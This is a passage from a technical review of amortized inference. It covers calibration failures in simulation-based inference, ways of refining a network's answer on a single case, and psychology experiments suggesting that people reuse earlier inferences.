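A process missing from the simulator can also produce data that look ordinary. If a loose bolt makes a pump grind, and the simulator has no loose bolts, Bayes' rule still gives a well-defined posterior of 36% for the filter and 64% for the bearing, even though neither caused the noise.

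Disagreement between networks gives some warning of unfamiliar data. Hülskamp and colleagues compared their full-size networks on 30 datasets within the range of the training prior and 38 that were too large, had too many columns or classes, or came from a different period or group than the context. The median divergence between the networks' forecasts was 0.0011 nats on the familiar datasets and 0.0043 on the others. The networks chose different labels for about 1.0% and 2.2% of predictions, respectively, but the difference between these rates was not statistically significant. Low disagreement doesn't prove accuracy. In the driving study described earlier, five transition networks agreed even though they had all lost the information about the obstacles.

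### Overconfident posteriors in the sciences

Simulation-based inference means inferring a simulator's parameters from real data. The simulator route described earlier is one such method, known as neural posterior estimation.

In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) tested several of these methods on seven problems, including estimating the masses of two colliding black holes from gravitational waves. They were mainly concerned about overconfidence, because a posterior that is too narrow may lead scientists to rule out the true value, while one that is too wide only keeps them from ruling out some false ones.

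Every method tested gave overconfident posteriors on at least one problem. The errors tended to be worse with few simulations, but even about 131,000, the largest number tested, didn't guarantee reliable results. Amortized methods were generally less overconfident than methods that fit a separate posterior to each observation. Averaging five separately trained networks consistently made the posteriors more cautious, though some remained overconfident. These experiments are several years old and covered problems with at most three inferred parameters, so they don't show how often today's methods fail. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) treats a perfect posterior as an unrealistic goal and recommends avoiding overconfidence instead.

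### What a calibration check can miss

Hermans and colleagues used a check called expected coverage:

1. Draw parameter values from the prior.
2. Run the simulator with these values to produce an observation.
3. Give the observation to the network and obtain its approximate posterior.
4. Find the smallest region that contains 90% of the posterior's probability.
5. Record whether the values from step 1 are inside this region.
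6. Repeat this for thousands of new draws and calculate how often they were inside.

If the posteriors are exact, their 90% credible regions should contain the true value close to 90% of the time. A lower figure means the network is overconfident on average, and a higher one means it is underconfident. Researchers usually repeat the check at other levels, such as 50% and 95%. The check is practical for amortized networks because each new observation takes only one pass through the network. To check a method that fits every posterior separately, Hermans and colleagues had to repeat the whole fitting procedure for 300 observations.

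The Gaussian encoder from the earlier example shows that a network can pass a coverage check while making large errors on rare observations. Its output is exact when the observation x is between −3 and 3, but outside that range its mean stays at 1.5 or −1.5. Its 90% regions contain the true value in 89.9% of all cases. With 5,000 test cases, random variation typically shifts the result by about 0.4 percentage points, so the check can't distinguish this encoder from a perfect one. At x = 6, its 90% region has only a 32% chance of containing the true value.

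The expected coverage check can also miss errors that affect every case. A network that ignores the observation and always outputs the prior has perfect expected coverage, because the true values also come from the prior. Hermans and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring how much information the posterior adds. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) gives further examples of incorrect posteriors that pass a related check. Whether that check detects an error depends on which quantities the researcher tests.

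A check can instead focus on cases similar to the real one. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version that tests whether inference works given the observed data, rather than across everything the prior allows. *Neural Posterior Estimation for Spatial Individual-Level Epidemic Models* (2026) used a similar local test on a disease outbreak. It simulated 50 outbreaks from parameter values that were plausible for the real outbreak according to a Markov chain, then compared two types of network with the chain on all 50.

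A graph neural network's estimates of the first parameter were close to the Markov chain's on the simulated outbreaks, with an average difference of −0.10 on a log scale. On the real outbreak the difference was 0.65, so the network's estimate was nearly twice the chain's. Only one of the 50 simulated outbreaks produced a difference that large, so the network's average error in simulation was a poor guide to its error on the real outbreak. A convolutional network's estimates were consistently about 0.5 lower than the chain's, and its 95% intervals were almost three times as wide.

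### Information lost inside the network

In neural simulation-based inference, a summary network usually compresses the data into a short list of numbers, and an inference network turns that list into a posterior. Olischläger, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision*, study what happens when the summary leaves out information about some of the parameters. They define the representation gap as the average KL divergence from the exact posterior given all the data to the exact posterior given only the summary. No inference network can recover the missing information, just as no later layer could recover what averaging had removed in Young's analysis.

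The gap can persist because of how the summary and inference networks learn. Suppose that early in training, one number in the summary contains no useful information about a parameter. The inference network learns to ignore that number and outputs the prior for the parameter. But the summary network learns only from changes in its output that affect the final posterior, so it gets almost no signal to make the ignored number informative. Training can stay stuck in this state for a long time.

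A calibration check can't detect this failure, because returning the prior for one parameter is perfectly calibrated. Olischläger and colleagues instead measure how well the summaries can reconstruct each independent combination of parameters. A low score for the worst combination shows that the summary has lost information. They propose an extra training loss that rewards the summary for predicting the posterior mean. In one toy problem and four realistic applications, this closed the gaps in all but one case. It also made training converge faster when simulations were plentiful.

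### When the simulator is wrong

Hermans and colleagues assumed that the simulator was correct. When it isn't, amortized and direct inference can fail in different ways. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), a paper on a software package for amortized inference, explains that a converged Markov chain still returns the posterior implied by the assumed model. An amortized network can instead drift towards an answer that reflects its training data and architecture.

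Suppose the simulator in the Gaussian example is correct except that the real sensor reads 10 units too high. The hidden quantity is 0 and the observation is 10. Exact inference with this simulator gives a mean of 5, which is wrong but follows from the simulator's assumptions. The encoder's output stops changing for observations above 3, so it gives a mean of 1.5. This is closer to the truth only by coincidence, because neither the simulator nor the data implies it.

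Kelly, Frazier and colleagues (2026) add in *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* that such extrapolation often makes a network's posterior overconfident. A broad prior creates a related problem, because most simulations may be irrelevant to the real data. In a detailed brain cell model they cite, 99.98% of the simulations drawn from the prior had undefined features.

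One method first runs a rough search for simulations that resemble the real observation, then trains mainly on those. It also explicitly models the mismatch between simulated and real data. This improved accuracy and calibration on two synthetic problems and one real one. But the network is specialized for one observation, so a very different case would need new training, which removes most of the benefit of amortization.

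O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, keep inference amortized by using many real observations, without needing the true parameters behind them. They train a network to imitate the simulator, add a layer of noise to its output, and fit this noise together with the posterior so that the combined model explains the real data. This improved calibration on several test problems with deliberately wrong simulators.

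This works only if the chosen type of noise can represent the simulator's errors. Even the best fit within that type doesn't guarantee reliable posteriors. O'Callaghan and colleagues also assume that the parameters keep their physical meaning. Simulator errors are particularly hard to correct when they leave the real data looking ordinary.

Summary networks may generalize to unfamiliar observations better than inference networks do. *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) suggests this based on a test with real radio signal measurements and a simulator known to be wrong. Extra computation on the real case, using the learned summaries, markedly improved the predictions. This is only one application, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

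### One network for many models

Training on a wider range of models can also reduce the number of unfamiliar cases. *CogFormer*, by Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), does this for psychological models of decision-making, which explain people's choices and reaction times with hidden quantities such as how fast a person accumulates evidence. Researchers often try many versions of these models, and an ordinary inference network must be retrained for each one.

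CogFormer is a single transformer that receives the data along with a description of the model to use. The experiments covered three families of models, for choices between two options, choices among several options, and responses on a continuous scale. They compared three setups, which were separate networks for individual models, one CogFormer per family, and one CogFormer for all three families. Each setup had a total budget of 32 million simulations. The table gives the normalized error of the parameter estimates.

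| Model family | Separate networks | CogFormer for one family | CogFormer for all families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 0.078 | 0.087 | 0.091 |
| Several options | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.117 |
| Continuous responses | 0.075 | 0.083 | 0.087 |

Covering more models made the estimates slightly less accurate and the posteriors a little wider. Calibration got slightly worse on two families but improved on the one with several options. The researchers also trained a classifier to tell samples from the single-family CogFormer's posteriors apart from those of the separate networks. It was right 67% to 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for identical posteriors. The posteriors for individual parameters were very similar, so the difference was mainly in how the network represented relationships between parameters. A larger simulation budget reduced this difference.

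The separate networks were themselves approximations, so this comparison measures only the extra error from covering more models, not the full distance to the exact posteriors. CogFormer also can't handle a completely new model without further training. It covers only data in which the order of the trials doesn't matter, which excludes models of people who learn or tire during an experiment.

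## Spending more computation on a single case

A user who doubts an inference network's answer can refine it by spending more computation on that one case, instead of running direct inference from scratch. A language model may do the same when it writes out its reasoning before answering. In the earlier example, a million cases took less than 13 hours with the network and nearly two years with direct inference. If ten refinement steps take one second per case, refining every case brings the network's time to about 12 days.

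### Gradient steps from the encoder's answer

The simplest method is ordinary variational inference with a better starting point:

1. Run the encoder to get a mean and a variance for each latent variable.
2. Draw latent values from this distribution and use them to estimate the gradient of the ELBO, which shows how the ELBO would change if the mean or variance changed slightly.
3. Move the mean and variance a small distance in the direction that raises the ELBO.
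4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times and keep the last distribution.

In the earlier Gaussian example, the encoder gave a mean of 1.5 for the observation x = 6, where the correct mean is 3. The gradient of the ELBO at a current mean m is x − 2m. This depends only on the observation and the current mean, so gradient steps can move the mean towards the correct value without being given it. The table shows the result of adding a quarter of the gradient to the mean at each step.

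| Steps taken | Mean | Amortization gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 2.63 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 2.81 | 0.04 |

Each step removes three quarters of the remaining gap, so the first step gains 1.69 nats and the third only 0.11.

Engineers can also refine during training, but must then choose which networks learn from the refined answer. *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference* (Shu, Bui and colleagues, 2019) describes two options. Rahul Krishnan, Dawen Liang and Matthew Hoffman (2017) trained the generative model on the refined answer and the encoder on the ELBO of its own unrefined answer. Yoon Kim and colleagues (2018) trained both networks together by passing gradients back through the refinement steps, so that the encoder learns to give good starting points. Their method, the semi-amortized variational autoencoder,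 requires second derivatives of the ELBO, which they approximated numerically. Pollastro and colleagues point out that its training memory and computation grow with the number of refinement steps.

### Learned update rules

In *Iterative Amortized Inference* (2018), Joseph Marino, Yisong Yue and Stephan Mandt replaced the fixed step size with a network that takes the current approximate posterior and the gradient of the ELBO as input and outputs the next approximate posterior. The network can then run again on its own output.

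A good update rule can need far fewer steps. In the Gaussian example, the best rule adds half the gradient to the mean, which takes the encoder's answer from 1.5 to exactly 3 in one step. It is just as exact for any other observation or starting mean. But the update rule is learned, so a network trained only on small gradients might handle a large one badly.

### Reusing the intermediate steps

Ordinary refinement throws away everything except the last distribution. Shu and colleagues keep the intermediate ones too. At each step i, their method draws a latent value z_i from the current distribution q_i and calculates the weight

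w_i = p(x, z_i) / q_i(z_i)

It then trains the generative model to raise the log of the average weight. In expectation, this log is a lower bound on log p(x), even though each distribution q_i depends on the earlier draws. Given those draws, q_i is fixed and the expected value of w_i is exactly p(x). The average of all the weights therefore also has expected value p(x), and Jensen's inequality gives the bound, as it did for the ELBO.

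The experiments compared this buffered method, using nine refinement steps, with three others: an ordinary variational autoencoder, a method that trained on the importance-weighted bound with ten draws and no refinement, and a method that used ten ordinary refinement steps. The table gives the average log-probability of test images in nats (higher is better).

| Test images | Ordinary | Ten draws, no refinement | Ten refinement steps | Buffered refinement |
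|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, greyscale (SVHN) | −2,202.9 | −2,148.7 | −2,074.4 | −2,059.6 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | −1,733.9 | −1,705.3 | −1,710.2 | −1,699.4 |
| Handwritten characters (Omniglot) | −89.8 | −89.0 | −89.7 | −88.8 |

Ten ordinary refinement steps gained 128 nats per image on house numbers, but they required ten additional forward and backward passes through the decoder for every training image. On the other two image sets, averaging over ten draws did better than ten ordinary steps, so refinement isn't always the best use of extra computation.

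These figures measure the generative models, because Shu and colleagues estimated the log-probability for every model with 500 refinement steps at test time. The ordinary model of house numbers had almost stopped using its latent variables, and its best approximate posteriors were on average only 0.4 nats from the prior. Its decoder predicts each pixel from the previous ones, so it can produce images without much help from the latent variables. Ten refinement steps during training improved inference enough to make those variables worth using, and the average distance rose to 45 nats.

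After the first 5,000 training steps, during which the researchers phased in the KL term, refinement barely changed the ELBO on handwritten characters, but its effect kept growing on house numbers and clothing.

Buffering can be as fast as ordinary refinement. Training the decoder on all ten weighted latent values would require more backward passes, but the method can instead train it on one, picked at random with probability proportional to its weight. On handwritten characters, this also overfitted less than using all ten.

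### Reweighting the network's samples

Importance sampling leaves the network's answer unchanged and corrects for its error by weighting the samples drawn from it. For the grinding pump, the weights are the ratios from the even-split answer, 0.16 for the filter and 0.28 for the bearing. Of 1,000 samples, about 500 will be filters and 500 bearings, so the total weights are about 80 and 140. The filter's share is 80/220, or 0.36, which matches the exact posterior.

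This works less well when the network's answer is far from the posterior. For x = 6 in the Gaussian example, the encoder's samples centre on 1.5 instead of 3, and a few of them carry nearly all the weight. By the usual measure, effective sample size, 1,000 samples are equivalent to only about 11 exact ones. After one gradient step from the earlier table, 1,000 samples are equivalent to about 325. The two kinds of refinement can therefore work well together.

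Ko and Domke combined reweighting with a single inference network that works for many models. The network takes the data and a description of the prior and of each observation's likelihood, and outputs a Gaussian posterior. Training it on models with up to 16 latent variables and 256 observations took less than 24 hours on one graphics processor. A pass takes about 15 milliseconds.

They also tested it on models up to twice those sizes. The table gives the average distance (lower is better) from a reference posterior that they obtained from long Markov chains.

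| What exceeded the training range | Network alone | Network with reweighting | Markov chain | Direct variational inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | 0.027 | 0.0013 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Observations and latent variables | 0.040 | 0.0039 | 0.0052 | 0.0041 |
| Latent variables | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.042 |

When both sizes grew, reweighting increased the time from 0.10 to 0.45 seconds, while the Markov chain took 157 seconds. The network ran on a graphics processor and the direct methods on a single processor core, where they had run faster in preliminary tests. Some of the differences in accuracy between reweighting and the direct methods are small enough to be noise.

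Reweighting helped much less when only the number of latent variables grew, and it made the estimates of the posterior's covariance worse. The effects of small errors in many latent variables multiply. If an error in one variable reduces the effective sample size to 90% of the number of samples drawn, the same error in each of 16 independent variables reduces it to 19%, and in each of 32 variables to 3%.

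Refinement can also make up for less training. Ko and Domke adapted the network to a type of likelihood absent from its training, either by training a small new component for about five hours or by retraining everything for more than eight. Before reweighting, full retraining was clearly more accurate, with an average error in the posterior mean of 0.079 compared with 0.117. After reweighting, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.033 and 0.032.

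### Steps that bring in new data

In *Iterative Amortized Inference*, which shares its title with the 2018 paper, Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) refine answers for a different reason. Their networks learn from a data set given as input, as prior-data fitted networks do, but can take in at most 100 observations per pass. Each refinement step therefore gives the network a new batch of observations and its previous prediction to revise.

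Splitting 1,000 observations into ten steps of 100 saves computation because a transformer compares every observation in a pass with every other. The ten steps need about 100,000 comparisons, and a single pass would need a million.

In one experiment, a network was trained on classification tasks made from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The table gives its error rates on new tasks from ImageNet and two other collections.

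| Test images | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 43.0% | 13.3% | 12.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.4% | 15.0% | 15.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.9% | 59.4% | 54.2% |

Most of the gain comes from the first five steps, and on CIFAR-10 the next five slightly increased the error. On the harder task of inferring the causal order of 20 variables, the error rate for unfamiliar kinds of causal relationships was 51% after one step, 33% after five and 61% after ten.

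These results don't measure how much of the amortization error refinement removes. Later steps use more data, so even an exact method would improve with each step. Mittal and colleagues also train each step to lower the error immediately, and they acknowledge that such greedy steps may not form the best sequence.

### Adapting the encoder without iteration

The instance-adaptive encoder of Pollastro and colleagues avoids repeated steps by having a second network adjust the encoder's weights for each observation. In their test with a known generative model, this raised the average ELBO from −7.83 to −6.36. The encoder's mean also moved much closer to the most probable latent value, and the posterior density at the mean rose from 53% to 84% of its maximum.

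The two networks had about 68 parameters in total. An ordinary encoder of that size reached an ELBO of −6.84, and an ordinary encoder needed about 116 parameters to match the adaptive one.

However, the combination is still one learned function from observations to answers. It may be a better function, but it can fail on rare cases for the same reasons as an ordinary encoder, and running it for longer won't improve its answer to a difficult case. Gradient steps that start from its output could still improve the answer.

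### Refining plans in a world model

A controller can also refine its choice of actions. Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026), in *LePlanner*, train a network to plan with a world model whose weights stay fixed. The world model converts camera images into a list of 192 numbers and predicts how these numbers change after each block of five actions. To reach a goal shown in an image, LePlanner works like this:

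1. A network proposes a plan of five action blocks.
2. The world model predicts the state after each block.
3. The network receives the plan, the predicted states and their distances from the goal, and outputs a correction to the whole plan.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has made three corrections.
5. The robot carries out the first block, takes a new image and plans again.

LePlanner is an example of amortized optimization, since it produces a plan instead of a posterior, but it replaces search just as an encoder replaces direct inference. It makes 20 predictions with the world model for each plan. The search method it replaces tests 300 candidate plans in each of 30 rounds, which takes 45,000 predictions. In practice, LePlanner was 3 to 49 times faster. This speedup is much smaller than the reduction in predictions, probably because a graphics processor can evaluate many candidates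 at once.

The network's training objective mattered as much as the refinement. An earlier version learned to reach the goal at the end of its five-block plan. But the robot replans after the first block, which resets the deadline, so the robot kept approaching the goal but delaying its arrival. LePlanner learns to reach the goal as early as the training recordings show is possible, then stay there.

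In the hardest comparison, a simulated agent pushes a T-shaped object into position. When the controllers replanned after every block, LePlanner succeeded in 94% of trials and the search in 34%. When they carried out whole plans before replanning, LePlanner succeeded in 88% and the search in 90%. Each rate comes from 50 trials, and Bansal and colleagues advise ignoring differences below about eight percentage points. Their headline figure of 98% on this task is the best of eleven sets of trials, which averaged 94.5%.

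All four test tasks were simulated. LePlanner also makes three corrections whether or not the plan needs them, and Bansal and colleagues leave varying that number for future work.

### When another step is worth taking

If a system can choose how many steps to run, a sensible rule is to continue while the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the time and computation the next step would take. The improvement is the expected value of the action the system would choose after the step, minus the value of the action it would choose now, both calculated with the updated probabilities. A step that can't change the action therefore has no value for the decision, even if it improves the approximation by many nats.

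Suppose an inference network gives a 64% probability that a garden pump has a worn bearing. Replacing the bearing costs $100, and leaving a worn one in place leads to $300 of damage, so replacement is worthwhile whenever the probability is above one third. If refinement could only move the estimate to between 55% and 73%, the owner should replace the bearing in any case, so refinement isn't worth paying for.

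Now suppose the pump cools a chemical plant. Replacing the bearing means a shutdown that costs $20,000, and leaving a worn one in place leads to $1 million of damage, so replacement is worthwhile if the probability of wear is above 2%. The network gives a probability of 1%, which favours leaving the pump alone. In past cases like this one, a refinement step lowered the probability to 0.5% nine times out of ten and raised it to 5.5% in the rest. At 5.5%, the expected damage is $55,000, so replacement would save $35,000. The step has a one in ten chance of producing this saving, so it is worth $3,500 on average. If it costs $50 in computing and delay, the plant should run it.

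The next decision depends on the result:

- At 5.5%, suppose another step would move the estimate to 4% or 7%. Both are above the threshold, so the plant should stop and replace the bearing.
- At 0.5%, suppose another step has a 10% chance of raising the estimate to 3.2%, where replacement would save $12,000. The step is worth $1,200, so the plant should continue.

A rule that looks only one step ahead can stop refinement too early, because several steps together may change a decision that no single step could. Margossian and Blei warn that the ELBO sometimes improves only after many steps. The rule also needs estimates of how much refinement usually changes the answer, and these are least reliable for rare cases, which have few past refinements to learn from.

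### What refinement can't fix

Refinement moves an answer towards the model's posterior, so it can make the answer worse when the model is wrong. In the earlier faulty-sensor example, the encoder gave a mean of 1.5 when the hidden quantity was 0. Gradient steps would raise the mean towards 5, the exact answer under the wrong model. The ELBO would rise at every step while the estimate moved further from the truth.

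Planning has a similar problem, since optimizing against a learned world model can find actions that succeed in the model only because it is inaccurate. Bansal and colleagues reduce this risk by penalizing actions that are unlikely under the training recordings.

Gradient steps can also settle on a poor answer close to where they started. Suppose a machine has two parts and the posterior is:

- only part A is broken: 30%
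- only part B is broken: 69.8%
- both are broken: 0.1%
- neither is broken: 0.1%

If the variational family treats the parts as independent, the ELBO has two local optima, one nearly certain that A is the broken part and one nearly certain that it is B. The first is 1.2 nats from the posterior and the second is 0.36 nats from it. An encoder that starts with a 90% probability that A is broken and a 10% probability that B is broken will reach the first, because every small change towards the second lowers the ELBO.

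Reweighting would have worked better here if it came before the gradient steps. About 10 in 1,000 samples from the encoder's original answer have only part B broken, and their large weights raise that fault's probability to roughly 70%. After the gradient steps, only about one sample in 80,000 has only part B broken, so reweighting 1,000 samples would almost certainly miss the more likely explanation.

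A system that refines only some cases must also recognize which ones need it. The Gaussian encoder is wrong in 3.4% of cases, so refining just those with ten steps each would add about a third of a step per case on average. Usually nobody knows which cases are wrong, so the system has to rely on warning signs, such as an ELBO that rises during a few trial steps, very unequal importance weights or disagreement within an ensemble.

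All of these signs can be absent when the answer is wrong. In the example with two parts, once the gradient steps have settled on part A, further steps don't raise the ELBO. The weights of 1,000 samples are also almost equal, because nearly all the samples represent the same fault. The answer would pass both checks, although it leaves out an explanation with a probability of about 70%.

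## Amortized inference in human judgment

Some psychologists think people amortize inference too. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, give the example of a picture that most people can't make sense of until they realize it shows a Dalmatian. After that, they recognize the dog immediately, so they are probably not repeating the original effort.

Many models of human reasoning borrow general-purpose inference algorithms from computer science. Gershman and Goodman call these algorithms memoryless because they answer each question independently of earlier ones. If people instead reuse earlier inferences, their answers to related questions, including any mistakes, should be linked, and they should answer faster when they have already done part of the work.

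### The defecting officers

Gershman and Goodman tested both predictions with a story about five military officers whom an enemy is trying to bribe. A general commands two officers, one of whom commands two more. The general has a 50% chance of defecting. Every other officer has a 70% chance of defecting if their superior defects and a 30% chance if their superior stays loyal.

The researchers told people what some of the officers had done and asked about another. The component question gave the choices of the two lowest officers and asked about their direct superior. The target question added the choice of the other middle officer and asked about the general. Someone who has answered the component question can reuse that answer for the target question.

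Suppose all three officers whose choices are known have defected. The correct answer to the component question is 84%, and combining it with the third officer's choice gives 80% for the general. A person who answered 60% to the component question and reasoned perfectly from there would answer 73% for the general.

In Experiment 1, 146 people answered six questions each. Half saw the component question before the target question, and half saw it after. They guessed whether the officer had defected and rated their confidence, which the researchers converted into a probability. The researchers then put each person's answer to the component question into the exact formula and compared the result with that person's answer to the target question.

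When the component question came first, the predicted and actual answers correlated at 0.28. When it came last, the correlation was −0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers also ran the analysis on a control question that had the same structure as the target but whose component nobody had answered. The component answers didn't predict the control answers in either order, which makes it less likely that the correlation arose because some people were more confident than others.

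The effect is small, with a correlation of 0.28, which means that the predictions account for about 8% of the variation in people's answers. With 73 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.05 to 0.48. The correlation was strong in the researchers' simulation of a reasoner who always reuses the component answer. People may reuse answers only some of the time, or other sources of variation may hide most of the effect.

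In Experiment 2, another 134 people answered the same questions as quickly as they could, and the researchers analysed the 103 who chose the more likely answer to the target question. Relative to the control question, people answered the target question faster if they had already answered its component (p < 0.05). However, the paper describes the order of the questions inconsistently. If the target question came last in one group and third in the other, as one description implies, practice could explain some of the difference.

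### How a biased answer spreads

Researchers can trace a mistake from one answer to the next more easily if they caused it. Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2017), in *Amortized Hypothesis Generation*, caused mistakes by rewording questions about photographs. They told people that a photograph contained a particular object, such as a table, and asked how likely it was to also contain an object beginning with C. Some people got this plain question. Others were asked about "a chair, a computer, a curtain or any other object beginning with C", or about "a cannon, a cow, a canoe or any other object beginning with C".

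All three versions are equivalent, but likely examples raise people's estimates and unlikely ones lower them. The proposed explanation is a mental search similar to a short Markov chain, starting from the objects named in the question. A search that starts from a chair tends to stay there, because few objects are more likely to be near a table. A search that starts from a canoe soon moves to something more plausible, which usually doesn't begin with C. A long enough search would give the same answer from any starting point, but people stop early.

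In the first experiment, 84 people answered such a question and then a follow-up about the same photograph, always in the plain form, such as the probability of an object beginning with C or R. Dasgupta (2019), in *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, gives the average answers for the 78 people in the analysis, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Examples in the first question | First answer | Follow-up answer |
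|---|---|---|
| Likely objects | 59 | 58 |
| None | 50 | 57 |
| Unlikely objects | 31 | 46 |

The unlikely examples lowered the first answer by 18 points and the follow-up by 10, although the follow-up mentioned no examples. The likely examples raised the first answer by 10 points and the follow-up by only 2, which wasn't significant in a simple comparison. A regression that allowed for differences between people and between objects estimated this second effect at 4 points, which was significant.

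### What people store

People might keep their final answer to the first question, or they might keep all the objects they thought of. Suppose the correct probabilities are 50% for C and 10% for R, so the correct answer to the follow-up is 60%. Suppose also that misleading examples lead someone to answer 60% for C alone.

- If she kept only the answer, she adds 10% for R and says 70%.
- If she kept 100 imagined objects, perhaps 60 begin with C and 8 with R. She pools them with 100 new, unbiased ones, of which 60 begin with C or R. This gives 128 out of 200, or 64%.

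Distraction should affect these strategies differently. If she kept the imagined objects and is distracted during the follow-up, she might think of only 50 new ones. Her answer would rise to 65%, because there would be fewer new objects to dilute the bias. If she kept only the answer, distraction matters most during the first question, because a shorter search stays closer to its misleading starting point.

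In the second experiment, 80 people had to remember three digits during either the first question or the follow-up. In half of the trials, the follow-up didn't share a letter with the first question. When the questions did share a letter, carry-over was 0.8 standard deviations if people were distracted during the first question and 0.56 if they were distracted during the follow-up. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that people store a summary, such as the final answer.

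This conclusion rests on a fairly small difference. In a regression reported in the thesis, unlikely examples lowered the follow-up answer by 6.9 points when the distraction came first and by 3.2 points when it came later. The gap of 3.7 points is slightly larger than its standard error of about 3. For likely examples, the effects were nearly equal, at 5.8 and 5.3 points.

When the questions shared no letter, none of the individual carry-over effects was statistically significant. But the effect size was 0.42 when the distraction came during the first question, so the experiment doesn't rule out carry-over. The correlation between the two answers was 0.15 without a shared letter and 0.41 with one.

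Dasgupta, Eric Schulz, Noah Goodman and Samuel Gershman published these results again in 2018 with a third experiment, in which the follow-up asked about the same letter but a different photograph. After a photograph with a chair, for example, the next one might contain a book, which appears in similar scenes, or a road, which doesn't. Likely examples had a significant effect on the follow-up for similar photographs but not for dissimilar ones. The difference between the two was not quite significant (p = 0.07), and the average effect sizes were only 0.17 and 0.11. Unlikely examples had no detectable effect, although they had produced the larger carry-over in the first experiment.

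### Two opposite errors

Stored answers can't easily explain the errors people make on questions that are new to them. Psychologists have known since the 1960s and 1970s that people make two kinds of error on such questions, in opposite directions.

Ward Edwards and his students told people that a bag contained mostly red or mostly blue poker chips, drew some chips from it and asked which kind of bag it was. People underreacted to the evidence, changing their minds less than Bayes' rule requires. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people a description of a man called Jack, drawn from a group of engineers and lawyers. Some participants heard that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others heard the reverse. The odds that Jack is an engineer should be 5.4 times as high in the first case, but the average estimates were 55% and 50% respectively. Participants underreacted to the prior,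 which psychologists call base rate neglect.

A simple formula covers both errors:

log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Exact inference has a = b = 1, and a weight below 1 means underreacting to the prior odds (a) or the evidence (b). For the grinding pump, the prior odds of a worn bearing were 1 to 4 and the likelihood ratio was 7, so the probability was 64%. It would be 78% with a = 0.5 and b = 1, and 40% with a = 1 and b = 0.5.

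### Learning which information to ignore

Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *A theory of learning to infer*, propose that both errors come from a recognition model in the brain. This inference network has limited capacity, so it becomes most accurate on the questions it receives often. They call the mix of questions the query distribution.

Suppose a wheel decides which of two urns a ball is drawn from. On half of the trials the wheel gives the left urn a 90% chance, and on the other half 10%. The ball's colour is weak evidence, because each colour is 1.5 times as likely to be drawn from one urn as from the other. If the wheel and the colour both favour the left urn, the odds for that urn are 9 × 1.5, or 13.5 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. If the wheel favours the left urn but the colour favours the right, the odds for the left urn are 9 ÷ 1.5, or 6 to 1, which is a probability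 of 86%.

Suppose a recognition model has so little capacity that it can use only the wheel or only the ball. Its best estimates from the wheel are 90% and 10%, which are on average 0.007 nats from the posterior. Its best estimates from the ball are 60% and 40%, which are on average 0.50 nats away. Training will therefore lead the model to ignore the ball. If the wheel were weak and the ball informative, the model would learn to ignore the wheel instead.

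Both kinds of training lead to errors when the questions change. Suppose the wheel now gives the left urn a 60% chance, but the ball is nine times as likely to come from the right urn. The correct probability for the left urn is 14%. A model that only reports the wheel's probability outputs 60%, which is an extreme underreaction to the evidence. A model that relies only on the ball outputs 10%, which is base rate neglect.

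### The urn experiment

Dasgupta and colleagues ran this experiment with 201 people. Everyone played ten games of ten trials, and each trial showed a picture of a wheel and two urns. In the first eight games, one group saw informative wheels (70% to 90%) and uninformative urns, in which 50% or 60% of the balls were blue. The other group saw the reverse. Both groups then played the same two test games, one of each kind.

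Dasgupta also trained neural networks on the trials that people in each group had seen. The table gives the weights on the prior and the evidence in the test games. The last column applies these weights to the example above, where the exact answer is 14%.

| Who answered, and what was informative in the first eight games | Weight on prior | Weight on evidence | Implied answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, wheel | 0.88 | 0.70 | 23% |
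| People, urns | 0.78 | 0.92 | 15% |
| Networks, wheel | 0.80 | 0.21 | 47% |
| Networks, urns | 0.29 | 0.71 | 19% |

People gave more weight to whichever source had been informative, as the theory predicts. Both groups answered the same kinds of test questions, so the difference must come from their earlier experience. But the effect was much smaller in people than in the networks. The weight on the prior changed by 0.10 in people and 0.51 in the networks, and the weight on the evidence changed by 0.22 in people and 0.50 in the networks. Eighty trials are a small part of anyone's experience with uncertain evidence, which may explain why people changed less than networks whose experience was mostly these trials.

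A similar pattern appears when people estimate a number. In an earlier study by Gershman, 117 people predicted the payoffs of slot machines, whose average payoffs varied widely for one group and little for the other. Dasgupta reanalysed the data and found that people in the wide-variation group changed their predictions more after seeing a payoff, even when exact inference called for the same change in both groups. Knowing what machines usually pay had been less useful to that group.

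### Older findings under the same theory

Dasgupta also applied the model to 15 published experiments with urns or poker chips, in which people underreacted to evidence more when the sample was larger and when each draw was more informative. A network with two hidden units made the same errors because it gave almost the same answer for strong and very strong evidence. A network with eight hidden units was close to exact, so the errors came from limited capacity. The small network's errors became much worse when 90% of its training cases contained almost no evidence either way.

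In another old experiment, people saw the results of spinning a biased coin and judged which side it favoured. They gave more weight to the proportion of heads (0.81) than to the number of spins (0.31). The network's weights were 0.67 and 0.48, respectively. The proportion of heads accounts for more of the variation in the correct answer, especially across the 12 results that the experimenters chose, so a model with limited capacity should rely on it more.

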